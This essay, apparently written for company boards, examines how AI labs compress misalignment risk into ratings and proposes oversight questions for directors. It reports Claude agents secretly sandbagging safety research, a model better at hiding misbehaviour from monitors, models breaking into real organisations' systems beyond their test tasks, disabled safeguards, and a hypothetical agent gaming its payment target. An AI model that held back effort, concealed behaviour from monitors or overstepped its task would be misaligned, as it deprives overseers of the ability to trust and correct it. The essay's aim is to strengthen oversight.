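Invented numbers can illustrate how much the expected harm depends on whether models can hide what they are doing. Suppose pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and would cause 100 units of harm, of which safeguards would fail to prevent 20%. The expected harm is 0.01 × 100 × 0.2, or 0.2 units. If models can hide what they are doing, staff have probably underestimated both percentages. With a 10% chance of misalignment and safeguards that fail to prevent 80% of the harm, the expected harm is 8 units, or 40 times as much. If there is a 5% chance that models can hide what they are doing, the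 overall expected harm is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 8, or 0.59 units, and about two thirds of it comes from that 5% chance.

The tests are reassuring only if the models were not sandbagging. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but expects it to become less true as models improve.

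One of Anthropic's own mistakes also weakens the claim. Its monitors often read a model's written reasoning. If the system that scores the model during training can read it too, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. The blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) describes how the scoring system was repeatedly given access to this reasoning. In the affected training runs, this happened in 5.1% of cases for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and in 0.2% to 2.7% for others. Mythos Preview was also noticeably better at concealing bad behaviour from monitors that could read its reasoning. The mistake may not have caused this, because more capable models may be better at concealment anyway.

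### From "very low" to "low"

In the executive summary, Anthropic reduces all this to one word, rating the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low". Its staff had used some version of "very low" since a trial report on the models then in public use (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The company repeated it in its *Risk Report* (2026) for February and in the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) released with Mythos Preview in April.

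| Date of report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude models in public use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Low" |

These ratings do not all measure the same thing. In February, Anthropic called the category "sabotage" and included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. By August, it had renamed the category and excluded honest mistakes. A narrower category should get a lower rating if nothing else changes, so the move to "low" may understate how much the company's view changed.

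Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. According to the blog post, the company thought the evidence could still support "very low" and raised the rating mainly because it had become less certain. A director can't tell from the rating whether the danger has grown, which would call for stronger safeguards, or the company has become less sure of its estimate, which would call for better tests.

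The incidents happened during tests of how well Claude models could attack computer systems. An outside partner had built the test environment, and Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a configuration error had given it internet access, and Claude broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic reported three cases on 30 July after scanning about 141,000 transcripts.

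That scan had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found no others as serious.

The January case is a reason to have had less confidence in the rating for Opus 4.6. The evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on that model and agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. METR said its confidence depended partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It did not know that an early version had broken into someone else's systems during a test. The rating may still have been right, since a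 break-in of this kind is far from a catastrophe, but the clean record was weaker evidence than it seemed.

### What a director would need besides the word

Describing the risk only as "low" leaves out the scope of the assessment, which covers only severe harm caused through eight pathways by models that existed on 15 July. It also leaves out the assumptions that the models can't hide what they are doing and that Anthropic's safeguards are switched on and working.

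The second assumption had already failed several times, according to the report's own account of problems in the company's safety work. The blog post describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while looking for training data that would seem harmless to monitors but make a model misaligned. One agent was uneasy about helping to get round safety monitoring, so it decided to polish old methods instead of looking for new ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents did the same. The automatic scores still looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slow and read the notebook.

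The agents' unease is easy to sympathise with, and they were open about it. But they were holding back effort on safety research, which is one of Anthropic's eight pathways. The company thinks this pathway would cause little harm, partly because it expects sceptical researchers to notice a serious slowdown. Researchers did notice in this case, but the agents had helped them by writing down what they were doing.

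In another failure, a filter for dangerous biological requests did not run on one stream of contractors' conversations with Claude from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal testing had switched off both the filter and its logs. The stream included about 50,000 people and 133 million conversations. Anthropic later had a model search the stored conversations, and people checked 62 that it flagged and found none that had given an attacker useful help. The February report, published during this period, did not assess this stream.

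Anthropic had also not finished studying its most recent evidence when it published the Risk Report. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos 5 had gone beyond its task in some of AISI's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43, with effects on real people and organisations. Anthropic published that assessment on 23 October, ten weeks after the Risk Report.

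A director needs to know that the assessment assumes models can't hide misbehaviour, because most of the argument fails without that assumption. The director also needs to know about safeguards that have failed unnoticed, because the board can pay for someone to test them, and about the assessment's date and any pending evidence, because these determine how long the rating is worth relying on. The definitions of pervasive and context-dependent misalignment can stay in the long version. The list of pathways can too, provided that someone outside the team that wrote it has checked it for gaps.

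All of that fits into a few lines: "The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models we had on 15 July is low, if they cannot hide misbehaviour from us. We recently found safeguards that had been off for up to eleven months. We have not yet reviewed nine test runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task."

Outside reviews may also reassure directors, but the terms of those reviews varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic also published a review by Claude, which Mowshowitz reports raised the concern that the company may be training its models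 to do well on the tests it uses to judge them. That criticism was useful, but a reader who doubts that Claude is aligned also has reason to doubt its review.

METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A board that received only the risk rating would learn that METR agreed with it, but would miss the disagreement about whether the models had crossed the threshold.

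### How the press shortened it further

Most people outside Anthropic learned about the report from news articles. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes one category of risk for catastrophic harms, such as biological weapons, and another for "smaller hazards". Three days later, the cybersecurity publication SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) summarised that article and gave AI models tampering with an organisation's systems as an example of the smaller hazards.

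This is wrong, because the first of the report's three threat models covers tampering of that kind, and all three concern catastrophes. In February, Anthropic had described the potential harm from such tampering as "in range of the very top risks we are concerned about". A security manager who read only SC Media's brief would have learned, correctly, that the rating had gone up, but would have thought it applied to a lesser problem.

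### Ninety-three pages for investors

A company could write much more than one word about its risks, as Anthropic did in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages. SpaceX used 38 pages for its risk factors. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at about 30% of the filing. At 240 words a minute, the section's 69,800 words would take almost five hours to read.

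Very few large listed companies mention misalignment in their public documents, but Anthropic does so explicitly. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that AI systems could, through misalignment or self-preserving behaviour, "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also tells investors that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce flaws into future models.

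The prospectus includes the main point missing from the one-word rating. Anthropic writes that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". In effect, Anthropic is warning that the first claim in the Risk Report may stop being true.

But an investor has to find that warning among many others. The same pages cover opposition to data centres, dependence on a few large customers and the difficulty of keeping staff. A company selling shares can be sued for leaving out a material risk but rarely for including a trivial one, so its lawyers have good reason to include everything. Even a 1,000-word discussion of misalignment would be only 1.4% of the risk factors, and readers couldn't tell from its length that much of the company's safety case depends on it.

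In practice, most investors rely on someone else to read the prospectus. Nolan's article appeared the day it became public and listed models "going rogue or causing catastrophe" first among five risks. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) published a close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He thinks Anthropic plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. So the warning reached the public quickly, but in new short versions whose writers had chosen what to put first.

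The warnings did not put investors off, and Anthropic raised more than $81 billion on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Buyers may have read the warnings and judged the shares worth the risk, or they may never have opened the document. The day before the sale, critics published a statement about the dangers of the company's work, and it has since gained more than 1,000 signatures.

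Chakravorti objects to the purpose of the risk factors rather than their length. He argues that they cover what AI might cost Anthropic's shareholders but leave out how the company's products might harm everyone else. He finds one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" describing who checks the AI and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires it to weigh the interests of people its conduct affects and to report on this periodically.

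His examples of missing harms are less convincing. They include a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content for OpenAI, and Anthropic could reasonably leave both out of its prospectus. He also runs the register of AI harms that he used to find the gaps. But his main point holds for misalignment. Securities law requires a prospectus to disclose what matters to investors, and the Risk Report covers what could cause a catastrophe. If a misaligned Claude agent cost each of a thousand small firms $50,000, the $50 million total would be too small for either document to have to mention.

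### Who can stop a model

A summary is more useful to people who can act on it. Anthropic's prospectus describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust elects and can remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. If the trustees thought a model was too dangerous, they could respond by replacing directors who insisted on using it.

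The founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them. He also considers the trust a good general governance body rather than one that specialises in AI safety. The trust could have asked for an outside review of the August Risk Report but had not. It does comment publicly once a year, at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026).

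OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's board, has the more direct power to require safety measures and halt a model's release. This power is part of the restructuring that the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. A group of staff reviews the test results first and makes recommendations to executives.

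Google DeepMind has no independent trust. Under its safety policy, the plan for any model that approaches a danger threshold goes to internal councils of Google staff. These councils are below the managers and board of Alphabet, the parent company. Alphabet's two founders control about half of the shareholder votes. An outsider who disagreed with a council's decision would have little formal power to change it.

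The power to block a release does not cover much of the danger from misalignment, because a model can cause harm before its release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in tests. Anthropic thinks catastrophic harm from misaligned models is more likely to come from its own internal use than from customers' use. It never planned to release Model 2. The Risk Report describes a review before a model is used internally, so directors could ask who has the authority to fail a model at that stage.

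This question became more pressing in late November, when Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff had found the internal models hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

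"Many employees" could mean a few dozen or most of the staff, so the article is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. It also doesn't contradict the August rating, because the models that worried people in November were probably newer than those in the report. Anthropic expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. A director who relied on the word "low" in late November would have been using a judgment about models more than four months old.

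### What regulators ask developers to name

Regulators also have short lists of risks, and the most important ones for developers mention loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how developers of the most capable models can comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It gives misalignment with human intent as one possible source of loss of control.

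The code also requires companies to look for serious risks beyond those four and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. Directors could do the same by keeping a short fixed list of risks and requiring a search for any it leaves out. But the duty to report depends on a company putting a model on the European market, so a company may not have to report on a model it only uses internally.

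California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers internal use. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around oversight. They must also send a state office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law doesn't prescribe the summary's contents, so a company could presumably send only a few words, such as "low risk".

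SB 53 counts a model's escape from its developer's or user's control as a catastrophic risk only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage. Companies must report some incidents below that threshold, such as loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Claude agents that held back effort and wrote about it in a notebook didn't hurt or deceive anyone, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report their behaviour.

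A company can use the same term in two senses. In a footnote to its February report, Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. Anyone comparing the company's reports with its California filings should check which definition applies.

SB 53 also requires large developers to let staff report dangers anonymously, and to pass those reports and the company's responses to officers and directors at least once a quarter. If employees used this channel to raise the fears that Axios described, the directors should have heard about them without relying on a manager's summary.

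Version 2.0 of the Hiroshima reporting framework has no question about which AI risks an organisation faces, even though the G7 code of conduct it is based on lists several specific dangers, including models that copy themselves.

Congress may add to these lists. None of the three main proposals on frontier AI had become law as of 4 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, but this would not address internal use before release unless the regulator can also act earlier. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

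The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could look at test results that a summary leaves out. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would give them a reason to prevent harm from misalignment whether or not misalignment appeared on a list of risks.

### Mythos Preview as a cybersecurity story

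When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, most public attention went to its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Because of that ability, Anthropic initially gave the model only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. In August, SC Media still identified it as the model that could automatically find severe vulnerabilities.

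In the alignment update published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic described the risk from the model's own misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who can take clients to more dangerous places than a less skilled guide can. A capable and generally well-behaved model may likewise be riskier than a clumsy one, because people give it harder tasks and more access.

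The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* is one of the few responses to address this second concern. It objects to the comparison because a climber chooses to go up the mountain. It argues that most people are more like passengers on an aircraft, with AI as the engine.

People who treat Mythos Preview as a cybersecurity risk will ask who might attack their company with it and how quickly staff can fix the flaws it finds. A bank's security team could answer those questions very well without ever considering what the model might do with the access the bank gives it, which people will ask about if they treat it as a loss-of-control risk.

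The cybersecurity label did a lot of good because companies' security teams could start repairing software at once. According to Anthropic's public benefit report, defenders using Claude found more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws. An announcement about a slightly higher risk of misaligned behaviour would probably have led to far less work.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins by the company's models and the AISI case to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Evidence from cybersecurity tests led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment, yet the Risk Report has no threat model for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz finds this omission odd.

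In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed itself, a security team could identify and correct the configuration error. The UK tests had no such error, because AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. AISI has since stopped giving models this access by default, which protects outsiders during its tests. But customers often need their AI agents to be online, so they also need to know how the model behaves with internet access.

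## Writing a short set of questions that covers misalignment

Hospitals and banks have relied on short lists and simple metrics for longer than AI companies have, and researchers have measured the results. The best-known example is the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. Surgical teams go through its 19 items aloud, some before the anaesthetic, some before the first cut and the rest before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm who the patient is, check whether antibiotics are due, introduce themselves by name, and count the needles and sponges.

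### One checklist, two results

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. They compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals adopted it with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

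Some of the improvement probably came from staff doing what was on the list. The share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. But at one hospital, staff were already completing all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients. That figure did not change, yet complications there fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain this, and so could the extra care people take when they know they are being studied.

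Ontario's hospitals adopted surgical checklists between 2008 and 2010, as the provincial government prepared to publish how often each hospital used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be chance, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% cut in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may still have done some good, but the interval rules out anything close to the near-halving of deaths in the first study.

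Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert, thought the Ontario teams had not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial in which Leape warned that "gaming is universal" and that nobody knows the true figure unless someone watches. Ontario also did not require formal team training, whereas researchers in the first study had visited every hospital. Scotland introduced the checklist over several years, with a local champion at each hospital. Its surgical death rate then fell after three flat years, according to The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t*, but there was no comparison group, so something else may have caused the fall.

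Ontario also had less room to improve. AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, notes that Ontario's death and complication rates before the checklist were about as low as those that earlier studies found after introducing it. Atul Gawande, who co-wrote the first study, thought three months was too soon to judge, according to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*. Urbach and colleagues, in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), reply that critics were quicker to blame the hospitals than to consider that the early before-and-after studies had exaggerated the benefit. Both sides are probably partly right, since the first study had no comparison group and nobody checked Ontario's compliance figures.

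Even where the checklist works, it may improve only the outcomes it targets. *The Creation of a Pediatric Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers*, a review of this research, reports improvements in targeted outcomes, such as infections, but not in deep-vein blood clots, which the checklist does not target. This would be expected if people mainly prevent the failures that someone asks them about.

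### A crude ratio that predicted bank failures

A simple measure can also predict trouble better than a complicated one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators judged a bank mainly by its risk-weighted ratio. This is the bank's capital, the money available to absorb losses, divided by its assets, with each asset weighted by its estimated risk. Large banks calculated many of the weights with their own models. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, without weights. A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%, but if its models give those assets an average weight of 25%, its risk-weighted ratio is a healthier-looking 16%.

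In a 2012 speech, Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England compared the two ratios at about 100 banks that each had assets of more than $100 billion at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis, 37 of the banks failed or needed government help. The risk-weighted ratios of these 37 had not differed significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average.

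The ranking reversed among about 8,500 mostly small US banks, where the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not reliably do so. Haldane and Madouros suggest that complex measures may work better for simpler banks. Alternatively, US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed some of them into riskier assets, since the ratio counts these the same as safe ones. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and also found that the leverage ratio did better for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

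Complex measures need a lot of data. Haldane and Madouros built a model from five indicators of a bank's health and tested it on other banks. When they built it using data from only 100 banks, it predicted failures less accurately than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, the model was more accurate than that assumption but still less accurate than a single indicator, the bank's holdings of cash and similar assets. Aikman and colleagues later found in simulations that simple methods are more likely to outperform complex ones when data are scarce and extreme losses are relatively common. Data on misalignment are certainly scarce, and extreme losses from it may well be relatively common too.

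### When a short list helps

A short summary therefore seems to help most when a longer assessment would depend on guesses. Nobody has enough data to calculate how likely an AI agent is to cause a severe loss, so directors may learn more from a crude total, such as the amount that all the company's agents can spend before a person checks. The leverage ratio worked partly because it did not let banks give an asset a weight of nearly zero, which UBS had in effect done with its mortgage securities. A short list also leaves directors more time to think about each risk. Haldane and Madouros suspect that bank supervisors who had to monitor many small risks overlooked the ones that could destroy a bank.

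The surgical studies suggest two more conditions, that someone does the work behind each item and that someone else checks it. Both are harder for a board to meet. A surgical team can act on an item immediately, but a director's question achieves nothing until a manager assigns staff to it. Doctors also knew that antibiotics prevent infections long before anyone put them on a checklist. No similar set of proven steps exists for misalignment, so it makes more sense for directors to ask what staff have found than whether they have completed a standard procedure.

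### One list for everyone, or several

If every company answered the same questions, regulators and investors could compare the answers, but many questions would be irrelevant to many companies. Saeri and colleagues propose a three-tier compromise for public reporting. All large companies would report on a small common core of risks, such as cyberattacks that use AI. Each company would add the risks that experts think its sector is vulnerable to, such as fraud for banks, and the risks it is responsible for because of its role in AI. For example, a bank that deploys AI would report on multi-agent risks, in which several AI systems interact badly.

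The idea comes from climate reporting, where companies report their own emissions separately from those of their suppliers and customers, and follow guidance for their sector. It also builds on companies' tendency to acknowledge the risks their sector is vulnerable to.

Which companies have to report on misalignment would depend largely on where regulators set the cut-offs. Developers would have to report on it because of their role, and banks because of their sector. A retailer might not have to, even if its AI agents pay suppliers, because experts rated its sector as less vulnerable than banking and misalignment as one of the risks for which deployers are least responsible.

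A board can choose its questions based on what its company's AI systems can do without approval, because it doesn't need to compare itself with other companies. A company whose AI only recommends products can manage with one question a year, but a company in any industry needs more if it lets agents pay bills or delete records.

### What to ask for, and from whom

Managers can usually answer questions about controls with facts, and the same controls protect against errors and hackers. A fixed limit also works even if everyone's estimate of the risk is wrong, which is why Haldane and Madouros favour simple prohibitions for banks. But a manager could describe every limit and log in the company without anyone having looked for misalignment. A deployer can therefore ask mainly about controls and add one question that describes misaligned behaviour in ordinary words, since some directors will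 take "misalignment" to mean a disagreement about strategy. A developer's board can use the term because the staff know it.

The drafter also has to decide whether to ask for a rating. Directors can compare ratings from one quarter to the next, but a rating of "low" gives them little to question. Asking what evidence would change the rating is more useful, because managers then have to commit to a threshold before they see the result. Suppose the manufacturer's head of finance says she would suspend the invoice agent if a monthly check of 200 disputed invoices found more than 10 split payments. If the agent were still splitting payments at the 2% rate found in the tests, the chance of finding that many would be less than 1%, so such a result would be a strong sign that its behaviour had got worse. The directors also learn from her answer that someone checks disputed invoices every month.

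Managers should normally answer first because they know the most about the systems, but they also have a stake in the answers. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) points out that in hospitals, the person who reports whether a team used the checklist is often a member of that team and may feel pressure to report good results. Internal auditors, who check a company's controls and usually report to a committee of the board, can verify a spending cap or count the invoices that someone checked by hand, but few of them could judge whether a model is hiding its abilities. A developer probably needs an outside evaluator for that, and the evaluator depends on the developer for access.

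### Five questions for a deployer

No board has tried the questions proposed in the next two tables, and the answers are invented. Those in the first table are answers the manufacturer with the invoice agent might give after capping the agent's total payments. The evasive answers are hard to challenge because all of them could be true.

| Question | Good answer | Evasive answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
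| What is the most our AI agents could spend or delete before a person noticed, and when did someone last test that? | "$1.4 million on disputed bills. The cap is $200,000 a day and someone checks every Monday. Auditors tried to get past the cap in March and failed." | "A person reviews every payment above $10,000." | "What stops a large number of smaller payments?" |
| When has an AI system met its target in a way we did not intend? | "It split 4 of 200 disputed bills in tests. We then checked 200 live ones by hand and found 5 more." | "We have had no AI incidents this quarter." | "How many cases did someone check by hand?" |
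| What have staff seen an AI system do that they still cannot explain? | "In May it reopened 12 settled disputes. We have blocked it from doing so, and the head of IT will report on the cause by September." | "We log all anomalies and investigate them." | "Which one has been open longest?" |
| What evidence would make us suspend this agent, and who is looking for it? | "More than 10 splits in the monthly check of 200. The head of finance can suspend the agent, and it took her six minutes in a drill." | "We keep the risk under continuous review." | "What number would change your mind?" |
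| What did the people who tested it want us to know that is not in this summary? | "They cannot tell how often it splits bills in daily work, because the records show split payments as normal. Their memo is attached." | "Nothing material." | "Can one of them join us for ten minutes?" |

Staff can answer the question about unexplained behaviour without first deciding whether an event was an error, an attack or misalignment. This matters because odd events are often ambiguous, and staff may otherwise leave them out until someone has classified them. However, a team that has not looked for such behaviour can honestly answer "nothing". Adding "How do we know?", as Touhill does to one of his questions about cyber defences, is a good general remedy.

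A coding agent deleted the customer database at PocketOS. If someone had asked the founder beforehand what the most an agent could delete was, he would probably have given a wrong answer. He would have been more likely to discover the mistake if they had also asked when someone last tested that answer.

Asking for what is missing from a summary can embarrass the person who wrote it, so it works best as a routine request. If testers' notes come with every summary, nobody has to accuse a manager of hiding something. The directors don't need to read all the notes, because a writer who knows that a director might read them will probably take more care over what to leave out.

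### Six questions for a developer

A developer's board has to ask more, because the developer's models may affect the evidence it uses to judge them. The answers in this table come from an imaginary company that uses its own models for research.

| Question | Good answer | Evasive answer | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do our models run without our usual monitoring, including in training and tests? | "In two sets of cybersecurity tests. The head of safety approved both until 30 June, and a separate team has checked that the models cannot reach the internet." | "We monitor the great majority of internal use." | "What is in the rest?" |
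| Which of our conclusions would fail if a misaligned model could hide what it was doing? | "Our 'low' rating would. We trained a model to hide sabotage, and our monitors caught 46 of 50 attempts. A more capable model might do better." | "We have found no evidence of deception." | "Would we have found it if it were there?" |
| What have staff seen a model do that they still cannot explain? | "It does worse on one kind of safety research than on similar work. It may be holding back, so we have stopped using it for that." | "We publish unexpected behaviour when we release a model." | "Which case worries the researchers most?" |
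| Which safeguards have failed or been off since the last report, and how did we find out? | "A filter was off for six weeks, and a contractor noticed by chance. We now send it a test message every day." | "We have fixed all known problems." | "How long could the next failure go unnoticed?" |
| What result would stop us using the next model internally, and who could stop it? | "Any attempt to disable a monitor. The head of safety can stop the model alone, and the chief executive must tell the board before restarting it." | "We would consider all the evidence together." | "How close has any result come to stopping us?" |
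| Who disagrees with this summary, and what did they want in it? | "An outside evaluator thinks we have passed our warning threshold for automated research. Two of our researchers object to 'low'. Their notes are attached." | "The outside evaluator agreed with our overall rating." | "What did the evaluator ask to see and not get?" |

Several of these questions benefit from hindsight about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's failed safeguards, so showing that they would have caught those problems would prove little. The questions about hidden behaviour and unexplained events are more general and may be more likely to reveal the next failure.

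These questions are also the hardest to answer well. A result such as 46 out of 50 depends on how skilfully staff trained the model to hide its sabotage, and a model that became misaligned on its own might hide sabotage differently. Directors cannot judge this themselves, but they can ask whether the people who set the test were independent of the people who built the monitors, and whether an outside evaluator chose any of the 50 attempts.

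### How the questions wear out

Managers learn what satisfies a board, and their answers can stop matching the work being done. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, used video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital to check how staff used the checklist. Patients' records listed 89% of the items as completed, but on video staff completed only 47%. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud. Still, staff typically spent about 40 seconds on the eight items meant to be checked before the first cut.

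To test for rehearsed answers, internal auditors could pick one of the year's answers at random and reconstruct it from the original records, without warning the managers who gave it. If the managers had said that someone checked 200 invoices by hand, the auditors would look for 200 records and recheck 20 of the invoices. The board would then see the reported figure beside the one the auditors found. A developer could ask an outside evaluator to do the same with transcripts of its models' work.

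Answers can also stop changing. In the first half of 2013, almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations, so patients could hardly use the figure to judge which hospital was safer. A board could remove the dates from this year's and last year's answers and ask someone outside the team which is which. If that person can't tell, even though the company has changed its models or given them more access, managers are probably copying old text. The board can then change the follow-up question or ask for a specific case. It should keep the wording of any question that produces a useful trend, since a spending cap that stays the same for three years may be good news.

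Finally, technology can make a sensible question obsolete. The surgical checklist includes an item on pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. North American hospitals had routinely monitored oxygen levels for decades, according to Urbach and colleagues, so the item probably changed little there. An obsolete question about AI could do more harm. "Does a person approve every large payment?" was reasonable when a company had one agent, but the honest answer could still be yes after fifty agents started making small payments on each other's advice.

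Turley and Brindle argue that the surgical checklist must keep changing with teams and technology. Every year, a board can have someone test its list on three recent AI incidents at other companies, again by working out what truthful answers would have been a month before each incident. If the answers would have given no warning in two of the three cases, the board replaces a question. It should also remove a question whenever it adds one, because lists tend to grow. The Copenhagen hospital's version of the 19-item checklist had 28 items.

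### What the questions cost

Suppose the five deployer questions take 20 minutes at each of four board meetings a year, plus 20 minutes of reading before each meeting. That comes to 2 hours 40 minutes a year for each director, about 1% of the 242 hours the average director spends on board work. Meeting time is scarcer, and if the full board meets for 30 hours a year, the questions take up more than 4% of it. For a developer, 45 minutes of discussion and 45 minutes of reading each quarter would take each director 6 hours a year and use 10% of the meeting time.

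Answering the questions takes more time than asking them. If checking an invoice by hand takes 15 minutes, checking 200 takes 50 hours. Doing this every quarter would take 200 hours a year, more than seven times as long as a board of ten would spend on the questions. The monthly check in the table would take 600 hours a year. A board that asks for such evidence without paying for the checks will probably get the evasive answers.

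A deployer's board has good reason to spend the time on more common failures instead. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, experts rated deployers' responsibility at 4.3 out of 5 for security flaws in AI, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and discrimination, compared with 3.8 for misalignment. These four kinds of failure happen often, and directors can see whether their attention is reducing them. Ordinary controls also limit much of the damage that a misaligned agent could do.

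The manufacturer's figures show when this case is strongest. Misread invoices could cost it up to $1 million a year. If 80 minutes of board discussion led to better scanning that halved this cost, the company would save up to $500,000 a year. Before the company caps its agent's payments, the agent could lose $150 million by paying every disputed bill. Questions about misalignment would then save as much as better scanning if they cut the yearly chance of that loss by a third of a percentage point, which seems achievable. With the cap, the agent can pay out at most $1.4 million between checks, so the questions would have to cut the yearly chance of that loss by about 36 percentage points to save as much. The board would then almost certainly do better to discuss scanning.

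A deployer's board could therefore go through all five questions when the company first lets an agent spend money or delete data, and again whenever the company changes the model or widens the agent's access. Between those reviews, the board could ask only how much the agents could spend or delete before anyone noticed, and leave the other questions to a committee or internal audit. A developer's board can delegate less, because a spending cap doesn't limit the harm from a model that distorts the company's own safety research.
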